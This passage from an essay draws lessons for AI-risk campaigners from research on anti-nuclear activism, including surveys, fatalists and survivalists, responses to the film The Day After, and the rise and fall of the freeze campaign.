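| Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food | Likely | No | Yes | Little |

On average, people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in a Chicago survey put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, and 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. Yet most had never signed a petition, written a letter or given money. Activists' opinions were only somewhat stronger than everyone else's, so opinions can't explain why so few people acted.

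Anti-nuclear activists thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and pictured screaming people and burning buildings. They believed that citizens working together could influence governments, and they had friends or relatives who supported them. Some studies also found that they felt more anger and less hopelessness. In Darland's thesis, protesters rated nuclear war as both more likely and more severe than other people did. So the people who saw more danger were also the ones protesting, which is encouraging for people who think an AI catastrophe is likely.

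This supports directing hope toward action and giving people collective work. Like the climate surveys, though, it can't show whether belief in protest came before protesting, and activists may have come to believe in protest because they protested. Many of the studies Fiske used were unpublished.

Fatalists didn't always give up on doing good. Preliminary research identified "altruistic fatalists", who thought nuclear war was quite possible and couldn't be prevented, and concluded that in the meantime they should work for the good of humanity. They resemble Franzen, with his farm for homeless people. Others, whom the researchers called hedonists, thought the danger justified enjoying themselves now. The same forecast can lead to either response, so what people do also depends on what they think they owe to others.

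The survivalists' example is a reason to be careful when promoting adaptation. They thought war could be survived but not prevented, and they had little faith in political action. Building shelters may not have made them passive, since people who had already given up on politics may have been more likely to build them. Still, anyone promoting defences against AI disasters should present them alongside prevention.

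The evidence on fear is unusually good because dozens of researchers studied *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack that millions of Americans watched in November 1983. Viewers became more pessimistic about survival, and for a few weeks people thought about nuclear war more. Some called anti-nuclear groups, mostly for information. But studies repeatedly found no change in viewers' opinions on arms control or in their belief that they could make a difference. The film had not suggested anything they could do. These findings fit the essayist's claim that frightening people is not enough. Fiske recommends pairing any frightening message with an action that people think will work and feel able to take.

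Antinuclear activists disagreed about why so few people joined them. The Australian doctor Helen Caldicott had recruited thousands with speeches about what one warhead would do to her listeners' town. By 1984 an ally was saying that the time for such speeches had passed, after an audience member interrupted to say that they knew all that and wanted to know what they could do. *Scared stiff*, a 1986 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that these tactics had numbed many people and that activists should appeal to anger, love, hope and action instead.

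Fiske offers a less dramatic explanation, that most people rarely thought about nuclear war and doubted that anything they did would matter. If their doubts were right, she writes, doing nothing was not irrational. She warns activists not to assume that everyone else feels the same urgency and has suppressed it. Surveys can't easily settle the dispute, because a numb person and an unconcerned one may give the same answers. But either explanation is a reason to give people something effective to do.

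The freeze campaign also supports the warning against relying on a single goal. It drew millions of new activists in 1982 because it offered credible hope. By 1985 many of them had lost faith in it. Some found another approach, and others went back to doing nothing.

The comparison with AI also has limits. Activists could picture nuclear war partly because Hiroshima had happened, and there has been no comparable event for AI. The activists also had a simple demand that most of the country already supported, and they addressed it to the two governments that owned nearly all the weapons. AI campaigners have to persuade governments to restrain private companies whose products many voters like and use every day.
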